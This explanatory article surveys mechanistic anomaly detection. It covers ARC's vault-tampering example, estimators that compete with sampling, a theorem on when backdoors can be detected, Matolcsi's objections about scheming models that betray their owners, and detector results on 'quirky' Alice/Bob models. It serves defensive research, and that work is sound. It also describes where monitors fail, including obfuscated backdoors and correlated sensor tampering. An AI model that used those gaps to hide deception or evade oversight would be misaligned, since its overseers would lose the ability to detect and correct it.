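### The smallest share

Even a perfect estimator would leave another problem. A network may have a thousand rules of thumb that each help to make the diamond look steady. Even if nobody tampered with a camera in any of the trusted examples, the predictor may have assigned tampering a small probability in some of them. The best explanation of its predictions would then include tampering as one reason why diamonds appear on camera, so the whole explanation would cover a case of tampering as well as it covers a case without it.

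The Alignment Research Center therefore tests whether an answer still has an explanation after the least important reasons are gone. In the simplest case there are N separate reasons, with probabilities p₁ to p_N, and only one of them operates at a time. The test then goes as follows:

1. Explain the behaviour on the trusted set as the sum p₁ + … + p_N.
2. Choose a bound ε that is larger than the total probability of all the bad reasons on that set.
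3. Call a selection of reasons, or sub-explanation, "plausibly good" if it accounts for at least 1 − ε of the behaviour there.
4. On a new input where the diamond appears safe, find the share of that appearance that each plausibly good sub-explanation accounts for, and take the smallest.
5. Flag the input if this smallest share is low.

We can put a lower bound on the share that the good reasons account for without knowing which reasons are bad. The bad ones add up to no more than ε, so the complete set of good reasons must be one of the plausibly good selections. It therefore accounts for at least the smallest share that any of those selections accounts for.

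Suppose that five reasons account for every prediction of a safe diamond on the trusted set, with the shares in the table below, and that ε is 0.001. A plausibly good selection must account for at least 0.999. It has to include the three most common reasons, because omitting even the least common of them, the guard, would lose 0.0991. It can include or omit each of the other two, the tampering and the power cut, because together they make up only 0.0009. On a new night, the test uses whichever of these four selections accounts for the least.

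| Why the diamond appears safe on the new night | Share on the trusted set | Smallest share accounted for | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody tries to steal it | 0.60 | 1 | Passes |
| The lock defeats a thief | 0.30 | 1 | Passes |
| A guard stops a thief | 0.0991 | 1 | Passes |
| Somebody tampers with the camera | 0.0005 | 0 | Flagged |
| A power cut traps a thief in the lift | 0.0004 | 0 | Flagged |

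The test catches the tampering but also flags the power cut, a rare but honest reason for the diamond to be safe. Changing ε can't fix this. The power cut is rarer than the tampering, so any ε large enough to let the test omit the tampering will let it omit the power cut too. If the developers set ε at 0.00045, below the true share of tampering, the test could omit only the power cut, so it would pass the tampering and flag the power cut. An ε of 0.1 would let it omit the guard as well, and it would raise an alarm every time the guard did his job.

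Results may also fall between 0 and 1. If the predictor's expectation of a safe diamond on some night rests 70% on the lock and 30% on tampering, the smallest share is 0.7, and the owners must decide whether that is enough.

On nights that resemble the trusted ones, the power cut would cause only about four false alarms in 10,000. Xu gave Filan a more general reason to expect few false alarms. If a million clean examples come from the same source as the new cases, anything that never happened in those examples should happen roughly one time in a million or less. A detector could therefore flag everything new and still raise few false alarms, and more clean examples would lower the rate further.

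The rate stays low only if the test has a limited choice of what to leave out. The test makes this choice after the new input arrives, so it can leave out a different reason each night. If the explanation divides the reasons too finely, as in the Center's example of a billion ways of predicting that objects stay put, the test can always leave out the one that mattered.

Arbitrary selections would be worse, because a sub-explanation could then consist of all five reasons "except on the night of 14 March". If that night is not in the trusted set, this sub-explanation would account for everything in the set and nothing on 14 March, so the test would flag that night whatever happened. The Center wants to pick terms from a sum, which does not allow such exceptions. Neyman suggests a similar search, for features of the network that still explain its high average score on the trusted inputs but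 predict a low score on the new one. Neyman also warns that searching too hard could make every input look anomalous.

### When a good answer is new

False alarms become a much bigger problem when the AI has to do something it never did on the trusted set. The test can leave out a clever new defence against theft, as it did the power cut, so it would flag the defence even if the predictor understood why the defence would work.

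Filan raised a similar case with Xu. An AI in charge of the Russian army finds that part of the army has begun a coup, a problem it has never had to think about. One could say that the AI is still applying the same general principles of reasoning, but Filan objected that a description that general might also cover an AI that has always been waiting for a chance to take over and now takes it.

The Alignment Research Center gives some reasons the test might be useful anyway. An AI limited to familiar mechanisms could still outperform people, and might carry out plans no human could follow, provided the diamond stayed on camera for the usual reason. When the concern is a model that might act against its owners, an alarm can prompt people to look more closely. In the vault, though, looking more closely may not help, because nobody can check whether the new defence worked.

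The Center's more ambitious answer is to use a second sensor. A camera normally shows a diamond because the diamond is safe, light from it reaches the lens, and the camera sends a signal. The picture alone gives us no way to single out the diamond's safety as the event that matters. If the diamond also sits on a pressure plate, we can trace both sensors' readings back through their causes, and the first cause they share is that the diamond is safe. A clever defence produces good readings by keeping the diamond safe, while a thief who tampers with the sensors has to deceive each of them separately.

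One of the Center's suggested experiments illustrates what it means to explain why two sensors agree. It uses the Game of Life, a grid of cells that become live or dead according to fixed rules, in which a small pattern called a glider travels diagonally. Two sensors each watch one cell. In all the trusted examples, the second sensor registers a live cell exactly 200 steps after the first because a single glider has travelled from one to the other. In a new case, two separate gliders reach the sensors 200 steps apart. Each glider explains one reading, but the interval between the readings is a coincidence.

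The amended vault test checks for the same gap. A plausibly good sub-explanation must now account for at least 1 − ε of the occasions in the trusted set when both sensors gave good readings. It must also account for each sensor's reading separately on the new night. Of the sub-explanations that meet both conditions, the test selects the one that accounts for the least of the agreement between the sensors.

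If a clever defence saves the diamond one night, a sub-explanation must include that fact to account for the camera's good reading. It must already include the link between the diamond's safety and the sensors' agreement, because that link accounts for nearly all of their agreement on the trusted set. Together, these explain why both readings are good, so the night passes the test.

On a night when a thief tampers with the sensors, the sub-explanation has to include the thief's effects on the camera and on the plate. But it can omit the fact that a thief who deceives one sensor tends to deceive the other, since that fact explains very little of the sensors' agreement on the trusted set. The sub-explanation then accounts for each reading but not for their agreement, so the test flags the night.

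Whether the amended test works depends on where the two histories meet. If both sensors sent their readings through a single recorder, the histories would first meet there, and a thief who altered the recorder's output would pass the test for the same reason that the clever defence does. ARC notes that the real world offers a far richer set of relationships than two sensors, which might define the diamond's safety more exactly. It considered the repair plausible for simple explanations that track averages and correlations separately, but postponed further work until it knew more about how explanations would divide into parts. It has since mostly paused work on mechanistic anomaly detection as a whole.

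## Whether such explanations can be found

The vault test assumes that somebody has already explained the predictor's behaviour. Since 2025 ARC has concentrated on producing such explanations, and it judges them against the ordinary way of estimating how often a network does something, which is to run it on many random inputs and count. If an explanation captures how the network works, a program that uses it should estimate the same frequency at least as accurately, with no more computation.

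### Competing with sampling

ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) illustrates the possible gain with a detector that labels a model's output catastrophic only if three conditions all hold, each of which holds on one input in a million. If they are independent, a catastrophe happens about once in 10¹⁸ inputs, so it would take about that many runs to see one. Someone who understood the model well enough to know the conditions are independent could estimate each condition's probability separately, with about three million runs in total, and multiply the results.

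The matching sampling principle is ARC's conjecture that good enough explanations always exist. Running a network on 1/ε² random inputs and averaging the results gives an estimate of its average output, with an expected squared error of ε² times the output's variance. According to the principle, every type of network has an estimator G that does at least as well in about the same time when given a suitable explanation π of the particular network. The explanation may be about as long as the list of the network's weights, and it need not be human-readable.

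Stated this way, the principle has a loophole, because π could simply contain the answer. ARC closes it by splitting the network's input into a context c and a remainder x, and asking for the average output over x in a randomly chosen context. A context of 100 bits has about 10³⁰ possible values, so π cannot list all the answers. For a network M with weights θ, the requirement is

E_c[(G(θ, π, c, ε) − E_x[M_θ(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² E_c[Var_x[M_θ(c, x)]],

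where E_c and E_x are averages over random contexts and remainders, and Var_x is the variance over remainders.

G must also be mechanistic, meaning it deduces its estimate from the network's structure. ARC has no formal definition of the word, but an example makes the intention fairly clear. Suppose a function takes 20-bit inputs, a crude analysis suggests that its average output is 0, and running it on 100 inputs then gives 1 every time. A sampler would estimate the average as 1. A mechanistic estimator would return 100/2²⁰, or about 0.0001, because it would count those 100 outputs as 1 and keep the estimate of 0 for the other million or so inputs until it had a structural reason to change it. If the function does always return 1, this estimate is terrible. ARC holds that a short explanation should then exist, and that G may return 1 only after receiving it.

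Michael Winer, a researcher at ARC, states the rule as never assuming that unobserved behaviour resembles observed behaviour. The rule applies to parts of a network as well as to the whole, so a correlation between two neurons on 100 samples doesn't count as established. It is this strict because a deceptive model might behave well only under test, which would defeat any inference from tested inputs to untested ones. The engineers make that inference when they trust a new verdict on a program because a thousand earlier verdicts were right. A mechanistic estimate would give them a different kind of reason to trust the new verdict.

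In general, ARC aims only to match sampling, because some facts about a network have no explanation. For example, a circuit might have 100 input bits but an output that depends on only the first ten, and it might happen to return 1 on 49% of the 1,024 combinations of those ten bits. An explanation can cover why the other 90 bits are irrelevant, but the 49% is an accident, and an estimator can find it only by checking the combinations. With time to check half of them, it would do slightly better than sampling. ARC expects much larger gains on trained networks, which have a lot of structure to exploit.

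### Passing a distribution through a network

ARC's main tool so far is cumulant propagation. Cumulants are numbers that summarise a probability distribution. First-order cumulants are averages, and second-order cumulants are variances and covariances, which measure how much quantities vary and how much they vary together. Cumulants of third and higher order are all zero for a normal distribution (the bell curve), so they measure departures from it. The method starts with the cumulants of the input and approximates each layer's cumulants from those of the previous layer, without running any input through the network.

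A network with two layers and two inputs is small enough to work through by hand. Let the inputs x₁ and x₂ be independent and normally distributed, with mean 0 and variance 1. The first layer computes x₁ and 0.6x₁ + 0.8x₂, and replaces either result with 0 if it is negative. The second layer subtracts the second number from the first, and again replaces a negative result with 0. The task is to estimate the average output.

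1. Before the first cut-off, both quantities have mean 0 and variance 1, and their covariance is 0.6.
2. After it, standard formulas for the normal distribution give each a mean of 0.399 and a variance of 0.341, with a covariance of 0.180.
3. Their difference therefore has mean 0 and variance 0.341 + 0.341 − 2 × 0.180 = 0.322.
4. If the difference were normally distributed, cutting off its negative values would leave an average of 0.227.

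The true average is 0.178. Ignoring the covariance in step 2 would have given an estimate of 0.329, so including it removes about two-thirds of the error. The remaining error arises because the difference isn't normally distributed. It is exactly zero whenever both first-layer results are negative, and it is sometimes large. Including the difference's fourth-order cumulant, which partly describes this shape, lowers the estimate to 0.206.

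The approximation is much better in a wide network. Each neuron adds up hundreds of numbers from the previous layer, and such sums tend to be close to normally distributed, so the higher-order cumulants are small and ignoring them adds little error.

### The result for wide random networks

In May 2026, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues proved this for random multilayer perceptrons in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*. Multilayer perceptrons are plain networks in which every neuron in a layer feeds every neuron in the next. Each layer has n neurons, the weights are drawn at random from a normal distribution with variance 2/n, and the inputs are also random. The estimator receives the weights of one network and estimates that network's average output over inputs.

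For a network of width n, sampling needs computation proportional to n²/ε² to reach a mean squared error of about ε². Wu and colleagues prove that, for a fixed number of layers, their best method needs computation proportional to only n/ε². The proof covers networks whose neurons apply polynomial functions, and it applies only at high accuracy, when ε² is at most about 1/n². If the method tracks cumulants up to order K, its squared error shrinks in proportion to 1/nᴷ as the network gets wider. The accuracy guarantee is an average over random networks, so the estimate for an unusual network could still be badly wrong.

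Wu and colleagues also tested the method on networks 256 neurons wide that use the same cut-off at zero as the worked example. With two hidden layers, its squared error was around 1,000 times smaller than that of sampling with the same amount of computation. With four layers it was about 10 to 100 times smaller, and with eight the method was less accurate than sampling once it tracked cumulants up to fourth order. They measured computation by counting arithmetic operations, but their present code spends most of its running time on minor steps that add little to that count.

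The cumulant method's advantage over sampling is largest for rare events, which matter most for safety. Wu and colleagues changed the last step so that the average output became the probability of an unusually high value, and gave both methods about as much computation as 5,695 samples require. With that much computation, sampling is worse than guessing zero for events rarer than about one in 5,700. The cumulant method's relative error was still under 30% for events a hundred times rarer.

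ARC acknowledges that its methods break down as the number of layers grows, and it set up a public contest to improve on them. The first-phase networks were 256 neurons wide and 32 layers deep, and the best entries tended to be variations on sampling, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026). The organisers made the second-phase networks 1,024 neurons wide and 16 layers deep to give methods like cumulant propagation a better chance. Narrow networks are also an open problem, because nobody knows whether a mechanistic method can keep up with sampling if the width stays fixed while the required accuracy increases.

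### Trained networks and real data

Random networks haven't learned anything, so they have no behaviour to trust. ARC starts with them because it hopes to adapt its methods to each step of training later. But training can make the higher-order cumulants large, and then dropping them is no longer safe. In 2025, ARC hadn't solved the problem for a network with one very wide hidden layer and a trained output layer, but it reported substantial progress with a different method, which uses extra information gathered during training.

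ARC's *AlgZoo* (2026) shows how early this work is. It is a collection of trained networks with between 8 and 1,408 parameters (weights). One family learned to find the position of the second-largest number in a list. For a list of two numbers, the network has ten parameters, and ARC's researchers could derive its error rate from them almost completely. The network in effect compares a multiple of one number with a multiple of the other. For most pairs of numbers, the multiples guarantee the right answer. For the remaining pairs, the multiples agree to within one part in 2,048, which leaves a small share of cases, about one in 13,000, where the network errs. The measured error rate is very close to this.

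The largest network that ARC more or less fully understood had 32 parameters. The next one its researchers studied closely has 432 parameters, handles lists of ten numbers and is right 95.3% of the time. They worked out what five of its sixteen hidden neurons do. One of these approximately tracks the largest number so far, excluding the most recent one. Using the same idea, they built a network by hand that is right 99% of the time, though it needs 22 hidden neurons. But they could not use what they knew to estimate the trained network's accuracy in a way that competes with sampling, because most of the other neurons are densely connected and the small errors in each description add up. Researchers can therefore describe several parts of a network correctly without explaining its performance, and a detector based on such a description would have no sound way to tell whether an answer departed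 from it.

Real inputs add a further difficulty, because nobody has a formula for the questions people will ask a chatbot. The estimator must learn about them from examples, which seems to break the rule against sampling. Winer argues that the estimator may use samples to learn about the source of the data but not about the model, because training has optimised the model's weights to look good to people, and possibly to fool them, while nobody has optimised nature that way. For example, if the inputs follow a normal distribution with an unknown mean, the estimator can infer the mean from samples and then calculate the model's average output from its structure. Winer adds that ARC has spent very little time on such problems.

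### Two views from inside the Center

Winer says that nobody has turned mechanistic anomaly detection into a mathematically well-defined conjecture or produced serious evidence for it. Winer cannot say how it would work and suspects that nobody else at ARC can either, although many colleagues remain optimistic. ARC paused most of its work on anomaly detection to explain good performance first, and Winer lists anomaly detection as optional in an outline of ARC's plan.

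The research notes *MAD Agenda* propose mathematical conjectures for which either a proof or a refutation would count as progress. Winer's complaint can still hold, because a conjecture can be useful to the field without stating what a working detector would have to achieve.

In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano (2026) is more hopeful about the programme as a whole. He came back to ARC as executive director to pursue what he describes as two bets. The first is that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation. He thinks this is very likely, because mathematicians and physicists have nearly always eventually explained surprising results. The second is that finding an explanation for something a network does is not much harder than training the network to do it. He thinks this is less than 50% likely.

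Christiano gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. If the approach is going to fail, he thinks there is a good chance of finding out within six to twelve months. In a comment under the post, he agrees that ARC cannot yet explain even the simplest networks to its own standard, and says that explaining the AlgZoo networks would be a huge milestone.

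These views conflict less than they seem to. Christiano's estimate concerns finding explanations and using them to predict how models behave. A further step is to use an explanation to separate good reasons for an observation from bad ones. He refers readers to ARC's older work on this and writes that ARC has not spent much time on it recently. This step is essential for answers that cannot be checked, and neither of them reports progress on it.

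### Matolcsi's objections

David Matolcsi worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025 and left sceptical. His *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection* (2025) begins with a simplified task called safe distillation. A trusted model T solves problems slowly, by reasoning at length. Developers train a faster model U to give the same answers, but fear that it will turn against them once in use. The detector must run about as fast as U and raise an alarm whenever U's answer differs from the one T would give. This task defines an anomaly clearly, and answers go unchecked only because checking is slow.

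Matolcsi doubts that U has parts that correspond to parts of T, as the natural plan for finding an explanation requires. In Matolcsi's chess example, T chooses a move by following every possible continuation to the end of the game, and U is a strong neural network that judges positions without doing so. They often choose the same move, but it is hard to see what in U could correspond to a branch of T's enormous search. Matolcsi expects similar trouble with a trusted model that reasons in many written steps or looks things up online. If it looks things up, its agreement with U would depend partly on what the internet contains.

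In reply to a question about chess programs under his own post, Christiano described an approach that needs no such matching. Given explanations of two programs, an estimator should be able to predict how often one beats the other from a given position, with less computation than playing the games would take. If one program stopped playing to win, its estimated win rate would drop, because whatever normally makes it win would no longer be operating. He expects explaining a chess program to be about as hard as explaining a language model. The approach also depends on the rules of chess, which define a win exactly. For a question whose answer nobody can check, there may be no exact definition of a correct answer to give the estimator.

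Somebody who had returned to ARC, apparently Christiano, answered the point about the internet more fully in a 2026 comment on Matolcsi's companion post *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (2025). In 2025 ARC still expected to accept some facts without explanation, such as that a queen is worth nine pawns. Matolcsi worried that "the model behaves well when asked" might be accepted in the same way. The commenter drops the idea of accepting facts this way and says ARC now means to explain everything that happens inside a computation. It would learn only facts about the outside world from data, and would prefer the simplest ones. The fact that "Obama" tends to follow "Barack" is simple, but the claim that a model always behaves well is about as complicated as the model.

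Another of Matolcsi's objections is that harmless novelty could cause false alarms, as when the vault test flags a clever new defence. Matolcsi finds it hard to believe that any boundary would include a defence by nanobots among the usual reasons but exclude sensor tampering, and suspects that even a robber's new type of drill would set off an alarm. Colleagues at ARC thought only stranger events would. The disagreement is hard to settle because there is no algorithm to test. An ARC researcher who replied under the companion post counted false alarms among the main objections, and added that Christiano still seemed to think they could be overcome.

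ARC's proposed way to tell tampering from an unfamiliar defence relies on tampering being fragile. If a plan involves doctoring two cameras, deleting half of it leaves one camera showing the diamond and the other showing an empty pedestal. Deleting half of an honest defence may let the thief succeed, but both cameras will then show that the diamond is gone. So the owners could use the predictor to see what the cameras would show under many incomplete versions of the plan, and reject the plan if the cameras disagree in any version. The two-sensor vault test relies on a similar idea.

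Matolcsi considers this clever but raises several difficulties:

- A plan with 40 actions has more than a trillion incomplete versions, though an efficient search might get round this.
- An AI that hires people to doctor the cameras may have no half-finished version of its plan to expose, because they either do the whole job or none of it.
- If the thief is the one trying to doctor the cameras, an honest AI has to protect each of them, and deleting half of its actions leaves one camera showing a false picture. The test would then reject an honest plan. ARC acknowledges this weakness and had no solution.

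Deleting parts of the explanation instead of parts of the plan might solve the problem of the hired helpers, since the explanation would mention each camera separately. But the explanation of an honest defence also includes facts such as that gravity is constant, and Matolcsi could not tell what the predicted pictures would look like without them. In a related exchange about an AI that builds another AI to do its work, the 2026 comment concedes that the first AI may not know whether the second is safe. ARC hopes to provide methods for aligning current kinds of AI system, but it offers no guarantee about the systems that those systems build.

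The last objection concerns a scheming model that behaves well in training and later betrays its owners, in both cases to gain power. If the usual reason for its behavior were defined broadly enough to include gaining power, the betrayal would count as normal, but a narrower definition would bring back the false alarms. The model may also have done small, unnoticed harm during training, in which case the trusted set already contains examples of the betrayal.

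One commenter replied that training determines which facts a model stores and which it derives from others, and that a search for explanations run alongside training would follow the same division. Since a deceptive model intends to deceive, its deception would appear as something derived, with its own explanation. Matolcsi was not persuaded, arguing that training favours simple models that perform well, which does not rule out schemers. The search would then have to spend effort explaining the scheming, even though this would not help explain the model's performance.

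By 2026 ARC thought it could avoid that choice. The explanation π would cover everything the network had learned, so a trillion-parameter network would need an explanation of about the same size. The estimator would calculate the accidental details, more finely the more computation it had. If this works, the explanation will contain the schemer's motive, but someone must still decide whether acting on that motive counts as normal.

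Christiano's comments suggest a way to avoid that decision too. The owners would ask the estimator how likely it is that an investigation of the current situation would find something horribly wrong. The estimated probability should rise sharply when a takeover attempt begins, even if the model's motive has never changed. He points out that this would not work for a takeover that no investigation would reveal. To cover that case, the owners would have to ask about what causes the observations, which is the same problem as in the vault example.

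### What a detector can guarantee

The obstacles so far have been practical or conceptual, but ARC's *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024) proves some limits on detection. It does so using a game between an attacker and a detector. The game involves functions that output yes or no, and both players know which class the functions come from.

1. The attacker picks a function f from the class and a distribution of inputs.
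2. Chance picks one input from that distribution as the trigger.
3. The attacker picks a second function f* from the class. It must give the opposite answer to f on the trigger, and may differ from f on at most a share ε of inputs.
4. The detector receives either f with a random input or f* with the trigger, at even odds, and has to say which. It may draw more inputs from the distribution.

The trigger is chosen at random. Without this rule, detection would be hopeless, because the attacker could choose an input on which a change would be especially easy to hide.

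If computation is unlimited, the outcome depends on the class's Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, the largest number d of inputs for which functions in the class can produce every possible pattern of answers. For example, the rules "yes if x is at least t", with one rule for each number t, have VC dimension 1, because they can give either answer on a single number, but no rule answers yes to one number and no to a larger one. For a class of VC dimension d, the detector can succeed almost every time if ε is much smaller than 1/d, but not if ε is about 1/d or larger.

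A simplified version of the proof shows how detection depends on learning. Suppose d is 10 and ε is one in ten million. The detector draws 10,000 random inputs and records the answers of the function it received. From these, a good enough learning procedure can predict the answer on a fresh random input with an error rate of at most about d/10,000, or 0.1%. The detector uses this procedure to predict the answer on the suspicious input, and raises an alarm if the function's answer is different. A normal case therefore causes a false alarm at most about 0.1% of the time. If the function is f*, there is at most a 0.1% chance that any of the 10,000 inputs falls where f* differs from f. If none does, the procedure learns from f's answers alone and predicts f's answer on the trigger. f* gives a different answer there, so the detector raises an alarm.

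When ε is at least 1/d, where d is the VC dimension, the attacker can use d equally likely inputs on which every pattern of answers is possible. Reversing one answer in a random pattern gives another random pattern, so the detector can only guess. A neural network's VC dimension typically grows at least as fast as its number of weights, so for a network with a trillion weights, the guarantee would cover only changes that affect well under one input in a trillion.

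With realistic limits on computation, if a program can efficiently learn a class of functions from random examples, a program can also efficiently defend that class. The reverse is false, because a detector can sometimes do better by looking at how the function reaches its answer, as with decision trees. A decision tree asks a series of yes-or-no questions about the input, each depending on earlier answers, until it reaches an endpoint, or leaf, that holds its answer.

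For trees with up to 1,000 leaves and inputs made of random bits, the detector can raise an alarm whenever an input reaches a leaf that fewer than one input in 100,000 would reach. This flags at most 1% of normal inputs. If a trigger reached a common leaf in both the original tree and the altered one, the two trees would disagree on every input that reaches both leaves, which is at least one input in ten billion. So if ε is smaller than this, a trigger that reached a common leaf in the original tree must reach a rare leaf in the altered one, and the detector catches it. This is a small, fully proved case of mechanistic anomaly detection, because the detector uses no information about what the tree is for and raises an alarm only when the tree handles an input in a very unusual way.

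No such method can work for programs in general if a common assumption in cryptography is right. An obfuscator rewrites a program so that it behaves the same but is very hard to understand. Indistinguishability obfuscation is a precise version of this, in which nobody with realistic computing power can tell which of two programs a rewritten version came from, provided the two are the same size and always give the same outputs. Most cryptographers believe it is possible. ARC proves that if it is, and if some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, then no efficient detector can defend the class of all programs of reasonable size.

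A large neural network can imitate any such program. So no efficient detector that receives only a finished network and an input can be guaranteed to work on every network, even when the trigger is random and the change is tiny. The theorem leaves open whether ordinary training ever produces networks that are this hard to analyze. Detectors could still work well on the networks people actually train, but a guarantee would require a further assumption about where the network came from.

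### Watching the network learn

ARC hopes to get around this by using the network's training history. Obfuscation hides structure from someone who sees only the finished program, but someone who watched the program being written could have noted the structure as it was added. Similarly, ARC hopes to record each new piece of structure as training adds it to the weights, and to give these records to the estimator as its explanation. Winer considers watching training necessary for any detector that has to withstand an adversary.

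*Competing with sampling* turns this into a stronger version of the matching sampling principle, called "train and explain". For every training procedure T, there should be an explaining procedure E that is given the same random choices as T, takes about as long to run, and produces an explanation good enough for the estimator to match sampling on average. If E took as long as T, training with an explanation would take twice as much compute as training alone, which ARC considers a small sacrifice for avoiding catastrophe.

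A network's training history can also provide facts that its weights do not reveal. Suppose a training procedure tries a huge number of random networks and keeps the one with the most extreme average output. That network has no structure that accounts for its average, and an estimator would treat it as an ordinary random network. An explainer that had a record of the search could report that the procedure selected the network for its extreme average. The estimator could not confirm this from the weights, so it would have to accept the report without checking it.

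It is still unclear what form the records should take. Winer's best guess involves compression. For example, a short program and the random numbers used in training are in principle enough to fully specify the game-playing network AlphaZero. The program contains the rules of the games and the learning procedure. Running it would mean repeating all of training, so a useful explanation might add longer programs that reproduce the network faster. Winer calls these thoughts half-baked and says ARC does not yet fully understand a single non-trivial problem of this type.

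The impossibility theorem does not rule out a detector that has the training history, because the detector in the game never sees how the attacker arrived at the function. This does not show that such a detector would work. It would also be of no use to people who receive a finished network from somebody else without a record of its training.

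## Detectors fitted to trusted examples

Most detectors so far record a model's activations on the trusted set, then measure how far its activations on a new case are from the recorded ones. This method doesn't require explaining the network or defining a mechanism, but it assumes that an unusual way of reaching an answer produces unusual activations.

The usual measure is the Mahalanobis distance, which allows for how much each activation normally varies and how activations vary together. Let μ be the list of average activations on the trusted set, and Σ the table of their variances and covariances. A new case with activations x is then at a distance

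d(x) = √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)).

Suppose we record only two activations. On the trusted set they average 5 and 3, each has a variance of 1, and their covariance is 0.8, so when one is high the other is usually high too. For a case that is u above average on the first and v above average on the second, the formula becomes d² = (u² + v² − 1.6uv)/0.36. A case with activations 7 and 5 is 2 above average on both, so d = √(1.6/0.36), or about 2.1. A case with activations 7 and 1 is 2 above average on the first and 2 below on the second, so d = √(14.4/0.36), or about 6.3. Checking each activation separately would treat these two cases alike, but the second is far more suspicious because it breaks the pattern that links the two activations.

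The Mahalanobis distance works best if the trusted cases form a single cluster. If they form two tight clusters, say one for "yes" answers and one for "no", a case halfway between them may lie exactly at the average and score zero, although no trusted case resembles it. The local outlier factor avoids this by comparing a new case only with the trusted cases nearest to it. The new case gets a high score if trusted cases are much sparser around it than around those neighbours.

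A layer in a real language model has thousands of activations. Meta's Llama 3 8B, for example, has 4,096 per layer at each position in the text, so Σ has over eight million distinct entries. A few thousand trusted examples cannot determine them all, so researchers simplify, for example by ignoring the covariances or first reducing each layer to a single number.

### Alice and Bob

To test whether such distances track mechanisms, researchers need a model that answers in two known ways. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, made such models by further training existing language models on two-choice questions that each name a character. The models learn to answer correctly when the character is Alice and by a faulty rule when it is Bob. Training eight language models on each of 12 question sets produced 96 "quirky" models.

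| Question | When Bob answers yes |
|---|---|
| Is this sum correct? | The result is the true sum with its first digit raised by one |
| Is this city in the northern hemisphere? | The city lies east of Greenwich |
| Does this city have more than 30,000 people? | The city is in one of the ten most populous countries |
| Is this review positive? | The review contains a word from a list of 2,000 positive words |

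Bob therefore accepts 12 + 14 = 36. His rules for cities and reviews are often right, because Mallen and colleagues wanted plausible mistakes.

The questions also vary in difficulty, with sums of small numbers and questions about large cities being easy. Mallen and colleagues fitted their detector only to Alice's prompts from the easiest quarter of the questions, then tested whether it could separate Alice's prompts from Bob's in the hardest quarter. Someone who can check only easy answers would likewise have to fit a detector to easy examples and use it on hard ones. Both groups of test prompts are harder than the examples used for fitting, so a good detector has to ignore difficulty and respond only to the faulty rule.

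They built the models mainly to test whether probes can read the truth from a model's activations when it answers as Bob. To detect anomalies, they reduced each layer to the output of one such probe and took the Mahalanobis distance of the resulting list. With the best probes, the AUROC averaged 0.95, and it was close to 1 on nearly all the question sets where the models had clearly learned to answer differently for Bob.

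These scores were misleadingly high because every trusted prompt contained the name "Alice" and no anomalous prompt did, so a detector could succeed just by checking for that name. EleutherAI, the non-profit laboratory behind much of this work, describes a harder version in its *MAD research update*. The researchers chose 16 names for Alice's role and 16 for Bob's. The trusted prompts used only four of Alice's names, and the test prompts used twelve other names from each group. Performance fell significantly, although the researchers had thought the change might matter little because a good probe for the answer should ignore whose name is in the prompt.

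### The 2025 study

*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) ran the harder version on Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. For Mistral, it compared the old and new prompts using the Mahalanobis distance on activations. The extra names did not improve detection on any set of questions except modular addition, and often made it much worse.

They also tried features meant to capture what influenced an answer. Attribution patching estimates how much the model's preference for "yes" over "no" would change if the output of one attention head, a component that carries information between positions in the text, were replaced with its average. A detector can compare these estimated effects with those on trusted prompts. The effects are closer to a mechanism than raw activations are, because activations may encode a fact that the model doesn't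 use in its answer.

Most detectors in the study used only the trusted examples. A few also used the whole batch of unlabelled test prompts, which let them search for directions in which the test activations varied much more than the trusted ones. This helps if many anomalies of one kind have already occurred, but not for catching the first one. The table gives the average AUROC of several detectors across the sets of questions.

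| Model | Features and score | All questions | Alice and Bob agree | Alice and Bob disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | Activations, local outlier factor | 0.846 | 0.841 | 0.807 |
| Mistral 7B | Activations, Mahalanobis | 0.816 | 0.828 | 0.790 |
| Mistral 7B | Attribution, local outlier factor | 0.850 | 0.844 | 0.840 |
| Mistral 7B | Activations, with the test batch | 0.936 | 0.926 | 0.964 |
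| Llama 3.1 8B | Activations, local outlier factor | 0.762 | 0.763 | 0.768 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Activations, Mahalanobis | 0.741 | 0.750 | 0.712 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Attribution, local outlier factor | 0.730 | 0.747 | 0.718 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Activations, with the test batch | 0.791 | 0.806 | 0.766 |

These averages combine very different results. On all five kinds of arithmetic, the best detector for Llama separated Alice from Bob perfectly, and the best for Mistral scored at least 0.976. On Llama's other five sets of questions, the average over all detectors was 0.53 or lower, which is about the same as guessing or worse.

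Three of those five failures are uninformative because Llama never learned to answer differently for Bob, so there was no sign of a second mechanism to detect. These three tasks were the science questions, the hemisphere questions, and judging whether one sentence implies or contradicts another. Without them, the average for Llama with the local outlier factor rises from 0.762 to 0.84.

The detectors did fail on population and sentiment, where they averaged 0.49 and 0.53, although EleutherAI's *MAD research update 2* describes the model as "unambiguously quirky" wherever it had learned Bob's rule. The choice of cities may have contributed to the failure on population. All the easy cities have more than 30,000 people and none of the hard ones do, so Alice's correct answer is always "yes" on the easy questions and always "no" on the hard ones. When Bob wrongly answers "yes" about a small town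 in a populous country, his answer resembles the trusted ones more than Alice's does. Yet the local outlier factor reached 0.987 for Mistral on the same questions, against 0.581 for Llama. On the five sets of questions that both models learned and both averages include, it scored 0.93 for Mistral and 0.80 for Llama.

The best predictor of a detector's success was the distance between Alice's and Bob's average activations. Johnston and colleagues divided the square of this distance by the total variance of the activations. No detector did well when this ratio was below 0.01, and few did badly when it was above 0.1. Calculating the ratio requires labelled examples of Bob's behaviour, which somebody looking for an unknown mechanism would not have. EleutherAI tried the spread of the model's outputs as a substitute and found only a weak relationship.

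Switching to another detector seldom helped. The results of the Mahalanobis detector and the local outlier factor had a correlation of 0.97 across sets of questions and layers. Another detector used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that represents activations as a large set of features, only a few of which are active at once. This detector counted the features that had never been active on a trusted prompt. Its results had a correlation of 0.99 with those of the Mahalanobis detector, so using the autoencoder's features added almost nothing.

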